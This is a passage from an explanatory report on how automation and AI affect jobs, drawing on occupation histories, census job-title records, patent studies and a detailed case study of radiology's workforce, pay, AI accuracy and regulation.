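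Navigation apps spread at about the same time as Uber and similar services. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) points out that these services let people drive passengers in their own cars without a chauffeur's licence or a taxi medallion, the permit that many cities required for each cab. A city that had the same navigation technology but kept its limit on medallions could have gained hardly any drivers. Ride-hailing also made it easier to find a car, which probably increased the demand for rides. The expertise theory explains why more people could do the job, but they also needed passengers and a legal way to carry them.

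Proofreaders' relative pay rose more, by about 20 percent. Wladawsky-Berger says they now work more like copy editors, improving a text's structure and style as well as its spelling. But a shortage of people who could do this harder work is unlikely to explain why the occupation shrank by 60 percent. Publishers with digital text no longer needed anyone to check that a typesetter had copied a manuscript correctly, and they may not have wanted much more copy editing than before. In that case, employment fell because demand was limited, and the people who stayed had the scarcer skill.

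As with travel agents, average pay may also have risen partly because lower-paid workers left. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from real pay rises and found signs of both, but their data were not precise enough to show how much each contributed. The 44 percent figure does not include proofreaders who lost their jobs.

### Bank tellers and travel agents

Bank tellers are the standard example of an occupation that survived automation. Cash machines spread through American banks from the 1970s and handed out cash, which many people regarded as the teller's main job. Yet the United States had at least as many tellers in 2010 as in 1980. Bessen made this example well known. His work on textiles and steel attributes the rise and fall of employment in those industries to changes in demand.

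According to Bessen, the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. That made a branch cheaper to run, and banks competing for customers opened more of them, raising the number of urban branches by 43 percent. The tellers who remained spent less time counting cash and more time dealing with customers and selling them other services.

By these two figures, the new branches made up for most of the lost teller jobs, but not all. If 100 branches with 20 tellers each become 143 branches with 13 each, the number of tellers falls from 2,000 to 1,859, or 7 percent. Banks expanded partly because branches became cheaper, but also because Congress removed most of the restrictions on opening branches across state lines in 1994 and the population was growing. Banks might have opened many of the new branches even without cash machines, though each would have needed more staff.

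Teller employment later fell steeply, from about 600,000 in 2008 to roughly 350,000 by 2023, according to federal figures. Customers had begun to check balances, pay bills and deposit cheques online and then on their phones, so they had less reason to visit a branch, and banks closed thousands of branches. Cash machines had taken over part of the work at the counter, but banking apps made many visits unnecessary, which also gave tellers fewer chances to do their other tasks, such as selling mortgages.

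The history of bank tellers gives some support to each side in the argument about AI. For more than twenty years after 1985, cash machines did not wipe out tellers, whose numbers at first grew. But teller employment fell in the decade after 2010. A list of the teller's tasks would have been little help in predicting either change, because the early growth depended on the number of branches and the later fall on whether customers still wanted to use them.

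The number of travel agents fell steeply while their relative pay rose, as happened with proofreaders, but it is less clear that the tasks they lost were easy ones. Before travel websites, searching for fares meant learning the coded commands of an airline reservation system, which few travellers could use. If that counts as expert work, the theory predicts lower pay and more agents, the opposite of what happened. Websites let customers do the task themselves, so unlike the employers of inventory clerks, they had no reason to hire the less skilled people who could now do it. Airlines also cut agents' commissions during the 1990s and largely abolished them by 2002, which would have closed many agencies even without the websites.

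### Patents and the earnings of individual workers

Studies of occupations count the people in a job at two dates, and these are mostly different people. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) instead studied what happens to workers already in a job when a technology arrives. They compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks, distinguished technologies that save labour from those that augment it, and linked the results to American administrative records of workers' earnings.

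Labour-saving and labour-augmenting technologies were both associated with slower earnings growth for people already in the exposed occupations. Labour-saving technologies were associated with lower earnings and a greater risk of job loss for all kinds of workers. With labour-augmenting technologies, the losses fell mainly on older and highly paid workers, even though the occupation's employment and total pay tended to rise. Autor and Thompson cite this group's research as evidence that new technology can make experienced workers' knowledge less valuable.

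An invented example shows how both results can hold. An occupation has 1,000 workers who each earn $50,000. New software makes the work more productive, but 200 experienced workers lose the advantage of knowing the old system, and their pay drops to $40,000. Employers hire 300 newcomers at $50,000. Employment rises 30 percent and the occupation's total pay rises 26 percent. Counting jobs would miss that a fifth of the original workers lost $10,000 a year and the rest gained nothing.

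Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) used language models to measure how exposed occupations were to new technologies over almost two centuries. Their paper for the Brookings Institution, *Technology and Labor Markets*, compared these measures with census data on employment. Over the twentieth century, technological progress shifted demand towards occupations with more educated workers, higher pay and a larger share of women. These shifts were large enough to matter economically.

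The trend may not continue. Liu and colleagues used a model calibrated to this history to explore the effects of AI, and it predicted a reversal, with demand moving towards occupations that require less education, pay less and employ more men. The projection depends on what AI turns out to be able to do, and it concerns the mix of jobs more than their total number. Still, it is a reason not to assume that educated workers will fare better because they did in the past.

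### Missing occupations and other causes

To compare occupations over four decades, Autor and Thompson included only those with matching titles in the 1977 and 2018 sources. Occupations that disappear tend to be absorbed into broader categories, where their decline is hard to see. This sample therefore probably makes automation look less harmful than it was, although it does include telephone operators and a few other occupations that lost most of their workers.

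The task lists also make the timing uncertain. The 1977 dictionary kept much of its material from the 1965 edition, so some tasks that Autor and Thompson count as lost after 1977 may have disappeared earlier. In the same decades, imports took work from textile machine operators, new rules let banks expand, and ride-hailing firms got around the limits on taxis. Comparing occupations within the same broad group removes some of these other influences, but not those that affected only one occupation. Autor and Thompson call their evidence ["illustrative rather than definitive"].

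The machines of those decades could also do fewer kinds of work because, unlike language models, they needed explicit rules. In the expertise model, every occupation keeps some generic tasks that need no special training and machines cannot do, such as greeting customers or boxing light items. Workers whose expert tasks are automated can always fall back on these. Many inventory clerks did so, at lower pay, but telephone operators could not because automatic switching left little work at the switchboard. Employment in an occupation depends more on whether AI leaves enough of this generic work than on whether the tasks it automates are easy or expert.

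## Long-run data on new kinds of work

Autor and Thompson could compare only occupations that existed in both 1977 and 2018, so their data leave out kinds of work that began in between. Optimists about automation often rely on such work when they argue that productivity gains create new roles.

The argument has three versions. In the first, employers hire more people for the same job, as when cheaper tax advice brings an accounting firm more clients. In the second, customers spend their savings elsewhere, such as at restaurants, which then hire. Both depend on demand, and neither requires new kinds of work. In the third, kinds of work appear that hardly anyone did before, such as maintaining wind turbines. Testing the third version requires a long record of what people call their jobs.

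### New titles in the census

The US Census Bureau keeps a record of new kinds of work in its index of about 35,000 job titles, which staff use to sort the occupations people write down into standard categories. When staff keep seeing a title that fits no existing entry, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. "Mental-health counselor" entered the index in 1970, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010.

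*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared successive editions of the index to find new job titles. It tried to exclude rewordings of existing titles. For example, it did not count "Software applications developer" because "Software developer" was already listed. It estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

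The 60 percent is an estimate, because the Census Bureau does not publish the number of workers under each title. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, the researchers assumed that 5 percent of its workers held them. That share could be far too high if only a few people had started to use the new titles.

The same team later obtained confidential survey answers from 2011 to 2023 and matched individual workers' descriptions of their jobs to the index. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) found that 18.3 percent of workers had titles introduced since 1970. The older method would have given about one in three. The direct count may be somewhat low, since the researchers required a closer match to call a job new. Changes in the occupation codes prevented them from counting back to 1940, but the 60 percent figure is probably also too high.

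Even an exact count would not show how many jobs exist only because of new kinds of work. Restaurants employed people who knew about wine long before 2010, and a sommelier might otherwise have worked as a waiter. The Census Bureau also tends to leave titles in the index after the work has disappeared, so researchers cannot use it to compare new kinds of work with lost ones.

### Inventions that add work and inventions that remove it

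To find out where new job titles come from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents with two descriptions of each occupation. They counted a patent as augmenting an occupation if it resembled the occupation's job titles, which indicate what its workers provide, and as automating it if it resembled the list of tasks those workers do. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails was augmenting for nail technicians, and a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat was automating for laundry workers.

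Occupations with 10 percent more augmenting patents gained new job titles about 2 percent faster over a decade. Among occupations with similar numbers of augmenting patents, automating patents had no clear relationship with new job titles.

The two kinds of patent also had opposite effects on employment. Over a decade, 10 percent more augmenting patents raised an occupation's employment by an estimated 0.36 percent, while 10 percent more automating patents lowered it by an estimated 0.42 percent. Because firms may invent more in occupations that are already growing, the researchers used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents. The two effects are hard to separate because the same occupations tend to attract both kinds of patent.

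These results are evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that automating a job creates new roles in it. New work came from inventions that expanded what workers could offer. But because the method compares occupations, it could miss cases where automation in one occupation leads to new work in another. One patent, for connecting healthcare administration systems, augmented the work of computer systems analysts and automated the work of health record technicians.

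Demand also affects how quickly new job titles appear. Competition from Chinese imports slowed their appearance in the occupations it affected, while changes in the age of the population sped it up in others, including nursing and food preparation. Some new titles, such as "Conference planner" and "Drama therapist", have no obvious invention behind them. If automation leaves customers with more money for such services, their spending could support new kinds of work as well as more of the old kinds.

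### Whether new tasks keep pace with lost ones

Acemoglu and Restrepo split American labour demand into displacement and reinstatement, which tests whether new tasks automatically make up for automated ones. The table shows their estimates for 1947–1987 and 1987–2017 alongside the patent results for 1940–1980 and 1980–2018.

| Measure | Earlier period | Later period | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement, per year | −0.48% | −0.70% | Acemoglu and Restrepo |
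| Reinstatement, per year | +0.47% | +0.35% | Acemoglu and Restrepo |
| Growth in total pay per head of population, per year | 2.5% | 1.33% | Acemoglu and Restrepo |
| New titles from 10% more augmenting patents, per decade | +2.6% | +1.4% | Autor and colleagues |
| Employment from 10% more augmenting patents, per decade | +0.52% | +0.28% | Autor and colleagues |
| Employment from 10% more automating patents, per decade | −0.28% | −0.51% | Autor and colleagues |

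The balance held until 1987 but not afterwards. Over the next thirty years, the shortfall of 0.35 percent a year added up to about 10 percent of labour demand. Total pay per head still rose over the period because productivity grew, but it hardly rose after 2000.

Acemoglu and Restrepo measure new tasks only indirectly, though their measure tends to be more favourable to labour in industries with many new job titles. Autor and colleagues warn that their patent measures are too novel to establish that automation has accelerated, and their estimate for automating patents before 1980 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Still, two quite different methods suggest that the balance moved against workers at around the same time.

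So if any mechanism restores the balance by itself, it failed to do so for thirty years. Acemoglu and Restrepo think the most likely reason is that incentives changed. The American tax code subsidises equipment and taxes employment, and large technology firms have built their businesses around automation. They also think ideas for productive new tasks may be running out, which would be harder for governments to fix.

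### Counts of work that AI has created

The census index contains no titles added after 2018, so it can't be used to count the work that chatbots have created. The largest published counts come from LinkedIn, the professional networking site. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) reports 1.3 million new roles, such as AI engineers and data annotators (people who label and review the examples used to train AI), and more than 600,000 new data-centre jobs. Fortune (2026) reported LinkedIn's conclusion that in the near term AI is "creating more jobs than it is replacing".

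That conclusion depends on reliable counts on both sides. LinkedIn bases its annual ranking of growing jobs on changes to members' profiles, which, according to Social Media Today, include updated information as well as new appointments. If a programmer starts calling herself an AI engineer, the count of AI engineers rises by one even though no employer has hired anyone. The 1.3 million may include many such changes. By the census researchers' stricter standard, "AI engineer" might not count as new, because "Artificial intelligence specialist" has been in the index since 2000.

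Some of the work seems to be new. PYMNTS's *AI Is Coming for Your Job Title* lists AI safety, evaluation and model governance as occupations that exist because generative systems raised new problems. It also describes how quickly a title can fade. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for chatbots, once looked like a possible six-figure profession, but employers increasingly treat it as one skill within a broader job.

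The best-measured gain so far is in construction. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimate that construction jobs exposed to data centres have grown by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the wider trend in construction, up from their June estimate of 212,000 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). They also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026.

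Subtracting one figure from the other does not give net job creation. The 319,000 is an estimated excess over a trend, and the 208,000 counts only cuts that companies announced and blamed on AI. It omits jobs lost when firms don't replace people who leave.

The construction jobs are also weak evidence of new kinds of work, because electricians and steelworkers were putting up large buildings long before chatbots. Investment has moved towards their industry, and the work on each site ends when the building is finished. Suppose, hypothetically, that a data centre takes 1,000 people one year to build and 50 people to run. A country that builds 20 a year employs 20,000 builders. If it stops after five years, 5,000 operating jobs remain. Opposition may slow construction in the United States, where 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against development in 2026, according to J.P.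 Morgan Asset Management figures reported in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026).

### A record and not a law

Even a perfect record of past job creation would not guarantee that enough new work will appear in future. Economists have often dismissed this worry as the "lump of labour" fallacy, David Schloss's 1891 term for the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Autor and colleagues agree that the amount of work is not fixed, but they consider the dismissal too quick, because machines may become the cheaper way to provide goods and services even if people always want more of them. They cite the economist Wassily Leontief, who in 1983 compared workers to farm horses. Farms went on producing food after tractors arrived, but the horses' role first shrank and then disappeared.

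The usual reply is that forecasters have never been able to list future jobs. In the 1900 census, Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as bicycle merchant, and ten years later they were inventors of airplanes. "Airplane designer" entered the census index of occupations in 1950. Someone in 1900 who could not think of any jobs in aviation would have been wrong to conclude that there would be none.

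This is a good answer to anyone who argues that no new jobs will appear because nobody can name them, but it gives no reason to expect a particular number, and guesses can be badly wrong. Fortune (2017) repeated a forecast that 85 percent of the jobs of 2030 had not yet been invented. In the direct count, all the titles introduced since 1970 covered less than a fifth of workers. The answer also does not address the comparison to horses, which depends on whether AI could do the new tasks too.

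### Who gets new work, where and how soon

The NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* gives the example of the internet, which probably reduced the demand for corporate librarians and created work for search engine optimisers. Librarians who lost their jobs did not necessarily get the new ones. In the survey data for 2011 to 2023, Autor and colleagues found that people under 30 were the most likely to do new work and people aged 55 to 64 the least likely. Workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to do new work than otherwise similar high-school graduates.

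Early signs from AI fit this pattern. "AI engineer" is the fastest-growing title for young workers on LinkedIn, according to CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says*. The people who lose work to AI may be older. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that workers aged 35 and over are hurt most.

New work has also moved away from the middle of the pay scale. In 1950, more than four in ten workers with new titles were in production or clerical occupations. In the recent data, more than four in ten were professionals or managers. New work for people without degrees shifted towards health and personal services, which typically pay less. The AI industry has a similar divide. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) gives median listed pay of $223,000 for a "member of technical staff",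 a common research and engineering job in AI labs, and $51,000 for a data annotator. Men made up 82 percent of people hired as technical staff in 2025 and about half of the annotators.

Work seems to pay more because it is new, at least for a while. People with technology-related job titles introduced since 2000 earned almost 10 percent more than similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county whose kind of work already existed in 1970. The difference was about zero for technology-related titles introduced in the 1970s. Autor and colleagues think the advantage fades as more people learn the work, though the newest jobs may simply be better ones.

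Cities have more new work than rural areas, and AI consultants are in particular demand in San Francisco, New York and Boston, according to Outlook Business' *AI Roles Lead LinkedIn's Fastest-Growing Jobs in 2026*. Governments can influence where new work appears. During the Second World War, the United States paid for large factories in certain counties. The share of workers in new kinds of work did not differ between these counties and comparable ones in 1940, but by 1950 it was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with the factories. The effect was small for such a large investment, but local people did benefit. Those who already lived in these counties in 1940 were more likely than similar people elsewhere to be doing new work ten years later.

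Jobs can disappear much faster than new kinds of work usually grow. When AT&T introduced mechanical switching city by city between 1920 and 1940, the number of local operators fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade. By contrast, job titles introduced since 1930 covered 7.2 percent of workers in 1950, and titles introduced since 1970 covered 18.3 percent in the recent data. Both figures average about 3.6 percent of the workforce per decade, though the growth was probably uneven. If AI displaced 10 percent of workers in five years and new kinds of work grew at their historical pace, they would employ less than 2 percent of the workforce by then, so most of the displaced workers would have to find existing kinds of jobs.

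## Radiology

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT and MRI scans and other medical images. In 2016 AI seemed likely to automate their work before almost anyone else's, because hospitals already stored millions of digital images and researchers could check a program's answers against confirmed diagnoses. Ten years later the United States has more radiologists, and hospitals struggle to hire enough. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) reports that technology executives at Davos and a White House paper have cited the profession in arguments about AI and jobs.

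### What Hinton said in 2016

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the best-known prediction about radiology at a conference in Toronto. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "completely obvious that within 5 years deep learning is going to do better" than they do. He said it might take ten years, but added that "we've got plenty of radiologists already". *Is the Singularity Near?*, an essay by a semi-retired radiologist, has the fullest transcript.

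Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would take over the diagnostic task. But whether to stop training radiologists also depends on what else they do, how many scans doctors order and what the law allows, and he had no special knowledge of those things.

If reading an image means detecting a single finding under test conditions, the prediction came true early. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet, a 2017 model, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. In 2025 Narayanan wrote that, as far as he could tell, nobody had identified a task at which human radiologists beat AI. But a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong, and most AI products are built to detect one thing. In *Premature Autopsy*, Wachter describes a demonstration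 in which software found a fracture in one forearm bone but missed one an inch away in the other bone, which its makers had not trained it on.

In 2023 Hinton gave deep learning another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, according to The New Republic. In 2025 he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, as AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he has also said he was off by about a factor of three, which would turn his five years into fifteen and move the date to about 2031.

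Hinton's prediction holds up if it is limited to image analysis, but his advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if reading images is nearly the whole job. Training a radiologist after medical school takes about six years, so the people who started in 2016 began to practise around 2022. If hospitals had followed the advice, the country would now lack five yearly classes, or more than 5,000 radiologists out of fewer than 40,000. Some students did stay away from the field. Wachter writes that graduates of American medical schools filled only 41 percent of the training places in 2020, and that the number choosing radiology had nearly doubled by 2024.

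### Numbers, pay and training places

Published figures for the growth in the number of American radiologists range from 5 to 17 percent, mainly because they cover different years and different groups of doctors.

| Who is in the count | First year | Last year | Growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists in a federal health workforce file | 34,328 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) | 12% | 0.9% |
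| Radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients | 30,723 (2014) | 36,024 (2023) | 17% | 1.8% |
| Active physicians whose main specialty is radiology | 27,197 (2021) | 28,618 (2024) | 5% | 1.7% |

The first row comes from *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* (AuntMinnie) and the second from Imaging Technology News (2024). The third comes from the medical colleges' association, as reproduced in *Number of active physicians by specialty* (Becker's ASC Review) and *How 1 million active US physicians break down across 52 specialties* (Becker's Physician Leadership). The association's totals are lower, probably because it lists some subspecialists separately. The figure of about 10 percent over ten years is a rounded estimate that the economist Christoph Herpfer gave to Fortune.

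The Medicare count may overstate growth if radiologists who were already practising enrolled during the period. The federal file starts four years earlier, so it may include some years of slower growth. The number of radiologists did not fall in any of the counts, but growth has been modest. In the federal file, the number rose from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people.

Radiologists' pay has risen faster than their numbers. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives an average of $571,000 for 2025, up 9 percent in a year. A second survey, in AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*, puts it at $609,684, up 6.6 percent. Mousa's figures show a 48 percent rise between 2015 and 2025, but consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same period, so the real gain was closer to 10 percent.

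In May 2026 a recruiting site counted 7,469 open radiology posts, including 1,470 that had been open for more than 60 days. The total is about one post for every five working radiologists, though some posts may be counted more than once. Claims of record vacancy rates need more care. *ASRT survey shows vacancy rates still high among imaging departments* (Allegretto, 2025) reports near-record rates, but they come from a survey by the society for technologists, who operate the scanners and do not interpret the images.

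Patients' waiting times are better evidence of a shortage. The average time to interpret a Medicare patient's scan rose from about 2.2 hours in 2014 to 4.6 hours in 2023, and the average for CT scans more than quadrupled, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits*.

Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that hospitals offered 1,478 radiology training places in 2026, 5 percent more than the year before. According to RT Medical's *Match Day 2026* (2026), 1,741 people applied for first-year diagnostic places, 14 percent fewer than at the 2023 peak, but programmes still filled nearly all their places. Training places grew by 33 percent between 2010 and 2025, much faster than the number of practising radiologists, partly because recent trainees have not finished and partly because radiologists now leave sooner. The American College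 of Radiology reports that the share quitting each year rose from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.5 percent in 2022.

Hospitals also have far more AI products to choose from. Mousa counts over 700 radiology products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while GRASP Lab gives 1,041 in February 2026, mostly because the counts were made at different times. Larger totals, such as the 1,400 in Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists, but will change their jobs*, include devices for other branches of medicine. Clearance does not show how many radiologists use these products, and Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists used any AI at all.

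### How much of the job is reading images

Optimists often say that radiologists spend only about a third of their time on images. The figure comes from a study in Vancouver, in which a trained observer followed 14 staff radiologists at three hospitals for about 154 hours in the autumn of 2012. *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) reports that they spent 36.4 percent of their time interpreting images, 12.7 percent deciding how technologists should carry out scans, and 43.8 percent on other work, such as supervising examinations, performing procedures, teaching and advising other doctors. Colleagues interrupted them six times an hour on average.

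These were daytime shifts in hospitals with trainees and patients nearby. A radiologist who works from home has fewer such duties. The American College of Radiology describes remote reading as an integral part of radiology departments. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded the AI company Rad AI, told Fortune that he used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. If the shift lasted ten hours, that would leave three or four minutes for each study and no time for anything else. *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training* cites a Japanese assumption that reporting takes about 60 percent of working time. The 36 percent figure describes radiologists on daytime hospital shifts, and remote readers are much more exposed.

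The share of time radiologists spend reading images does not explain why their jobs have survived, even where the estimate is accurate. In the Vancouver hospitals the share was 36%, so if software did all the image reading and nothing else changed, 64 radiologists could do the work of 100. Herpfer argues that radiologists would instead spend more time on their other tasks. That may be good for patients, but somebody has to pay for the extra time, and American insurers mostly pay radiologists for interpreting images.

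The way the tasks fit together gives radiologists more protection. A radiologist who advises a surgeon needs to have looked at the scan, which makes the job a strong bundle. Wachter recalls a colleague in the early 1980s who would call the same faint smudge on an X-ray normal or a sign of pneumonia, depending on the patient's risk of AIDS. A program with access to the medical record could use such information too, so this protection may weaken.

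### Accuracy in everyday practice

Models can perform up to 20 percentage points worse on images from hospitals that didn't supply their training data, according to Mousa. Scanners differ, and developers often leave blurred or ambiguous images out of their data. Among products cleared in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent were tested on data from a single hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

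An earlier generation of software showed that good test results do not guarantee better care. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms (breast X-rays) in 1998, after trials in which radiologists did better with it. In 2001 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying $7 extra for each mammogram read with the software. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74 percent of mammograms.

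Researchers then examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors ordered 20 percent more biopsies but did not find more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

The software seems to have changed how doctors behaved. In a 2004 experiment, 20 specialists who read mammograms with its prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group without the prompts found 68 percent. The gap was widest where the software had missed the cancer, which suggests doctors took the absence of a prompt as reassurance.

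Today's models are far better, but using them alongside a doctor is still difficult. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, imagines a tool that finds 95 percent of lung nodules when radiologists find 90 percent. If the tool and the radiologist missed nodules independently, together they would find 99.5 percent. But the radiologist would still have to reject the tool's false alarms without dismissing its correct ones. That takes time, and Langlotz says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down. *Workload of diagnostic radiologists in the foreseeable future* reviewed imaging research and found that more than 86 percent of the AI studies described methods that would add to the workload.

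So Narayanan may be right about individual tasks even if jobs are bundles of tasks. A tool can find nodules better than a radiologist and still save no labour if the radiologist has to look at every scan.

### Signatures, insurance and payment

The FDA treats software that assists a doctor differently from software that works alone. With an assistive product, a licensed physician must read the scan and sign the report, and the maker has to show only that the product performs as well as one already on sale. The maker of an autonomous product must also prove that the product rejects images it cannot assess reliably. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is cleared for autonomous use. It accepts only adults who have not already been diagnosed with such damage, and it refers patients to a specialist if their photographs are poor.

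Insurers add further barriers. Many malpractice policies now cover only readings that a physician has reviewed, because a software fault could harm thousands of patients, while a radiologist's mistake harms one. One insurer sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". To deal with this, the maker of IDx-DR agreed to pay for damage caused by the software's errors if clinics follow the label. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) pay for a study only if a licensed physician does the final read.

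A hospital that let software read scans alone would therefore lose income and carry the legal risk itself. That removes most of the incentive to try, even where the software is accurate enough. Governments and insurers could change these rules, but the concern that one fault could harm many patients would remain.

### More scans after the end of film

Radiologists' productivity rose sharply once before, in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images and radiologists no longer had to wait for somebody to fetch and hang the films. Mousa cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital in which productivity rose 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. In the United States, the number of imaging studies per 1,000 insured patients rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

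Mousa treats this as a case of the Jevons paradox, though results mostly became faster rather than cheaper. The median wait for an X-ray report on a patient discharged from an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors can use a scan for urgent decisions only if the result arrives in time, and whole-body CT for accident victims went from rare to common.

A 60 percent rise in scans would more than offset a 27 percent gain in productivity. With a 98 percent gain, the number of CT scans would have to nearly double to keep the same number of readers busy. But doctors would have ordered more scans in those years anyway, because scanners improved and the population aged. The history shows that demand for imaging can grow enough to protect jobs, but not how much of the growth came from faster reading.

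### AI in daily use

The strongest evidence on current AI comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the ordinary screening group. In the AI group, software assessed each mammogram first, then one radiologist read it if it seemed benign, and two did if anything looked suspicious. Wachter reports that in interim results from about 80,000 women, screening with AI detected 20 percent more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading by 44 percent, or nearly 37,000 readings.

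Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, covering about 106,000 women. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and produced no more false alarms. The totals behind these percentages include cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, which the interim comparison left out. Such cancers were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

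The Swedish trial is good evidence that AI can save a great deal of specialist labour without making care worse. The result does not carry over directly to American jobs, because one radiologist usually reads each mammogram in the United States. Every woman in the trial still had at least one human reader, so the same procedure would save an American clinic no readings. To save readings there, AI would have to clear some mammograms without a radiologist, which the trial did not test.

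Software that drafts reports saves less time, but on more kinds of scan. Physics World reports that the average time per X-ray report fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5 percent, when one hospital system used AI drafts. Over five months, this reduced the work from about 79 radiologist shifts to 67. Reviewers found no difference in accuracy, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*, but the researchers had not assigned cases at random. At Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, a tool that assesses lung nodules cut the median reporting time for a chest CT from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes, according to AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time*.

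Both savings are about 15 percent, so an 18 percent rise in the number of scans would offset either one. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025.

In 2026 companies moved closer to having AI do the complete first reading. Aidoc is testing a product called First Read that interprets images and drafts a full report. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes results Aidoc released in November from more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, in which independent specialists judged reports without knowing which were prepared with the software. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reports that new "AI-native" radiology practices also say AI makes their radiologists more efficient. These developments weaken the argument that AI can find only one thing at a time, but radiologists remain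 part of the process in both.

The radiologist Andrew Moriarity thinks AI for radiology is still at an early stage. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026), he compares it to the first self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as an ordinary car.

### A projection of 33 percent fewer hours

*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) assesses radiologists' exposure to AI, as exposure scores do for every occupation, but uses estimates of the time each tool would save. Langlotz projects that AI will reduce the hours radiologists need for a given amount of work by 33 percent in five years, with a range of 14 to 49 percent.

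He averaged two observational studies, one of them the Vancouver study, and assigned 66.7 percent of working time to performing and interpreting imaging studies, a broader category than the one behind Vancouver's 36 percent. He then estimated the effect of 15 uses of AI. In his base case, drafting reports with AI cuts interpretation time by 20 percent, and automatic selection of scan settings cuts the time spent on that task by 60 percent. His largest assumption is that AI clears 50 percent of mammograms, 40 percent of X-rays and 3 percent of other imaging studies as normal without a radiologist reading them, which he calls delegation.

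Langlotz treats the effects as independent, so they multiply. For X-rays, the time left after delegation, report drafting, summaries of the patient's record, detection, triage, suggested diagnoses and extra incidental findings is

0.60 × 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 1.02 = 0.45

The last factor is above one because AI will also find things that radiologists then have to check and report. Repeating the calculation for other images shows how much the result depends on delegation.

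| Kind of image | Fall in reading time with delegation | Fall without delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 62% | 23% |
| X-rays | 55% | 26% |
| CT scans | 26% | 24% |

Without any delegation, the overall fall would be roughly 23 percent instead of 33. Langlotz had no published measurements for many of the effects, so he used his own judgment. He also left out the work of monitoring the AI systems. He considers his projection the upper end of what is likely, because few organisations will adopt every tool within five years.

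Langlotz nevertheless expects no job losses, because he thinks growth in imaging will more than offset the time saved. If hours per study fell by 33 percent, the number of studies would have to rise by 49 percent to keep total hours constant, or about 8 percent a year for five years. He cites a near doubling of CT, MRI and similar studies over the past decade, which is about 7 percent a year. At that rate, total radiologist hours would be about 5 percent lower after five years. In that case, his conclusion depends on slower adoption or on the existing shortage of radiologists absorbing the difference. With the low estimate of 14 percent, growth of about 3 percent a year would be enough.

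### Whether radiology is a special case

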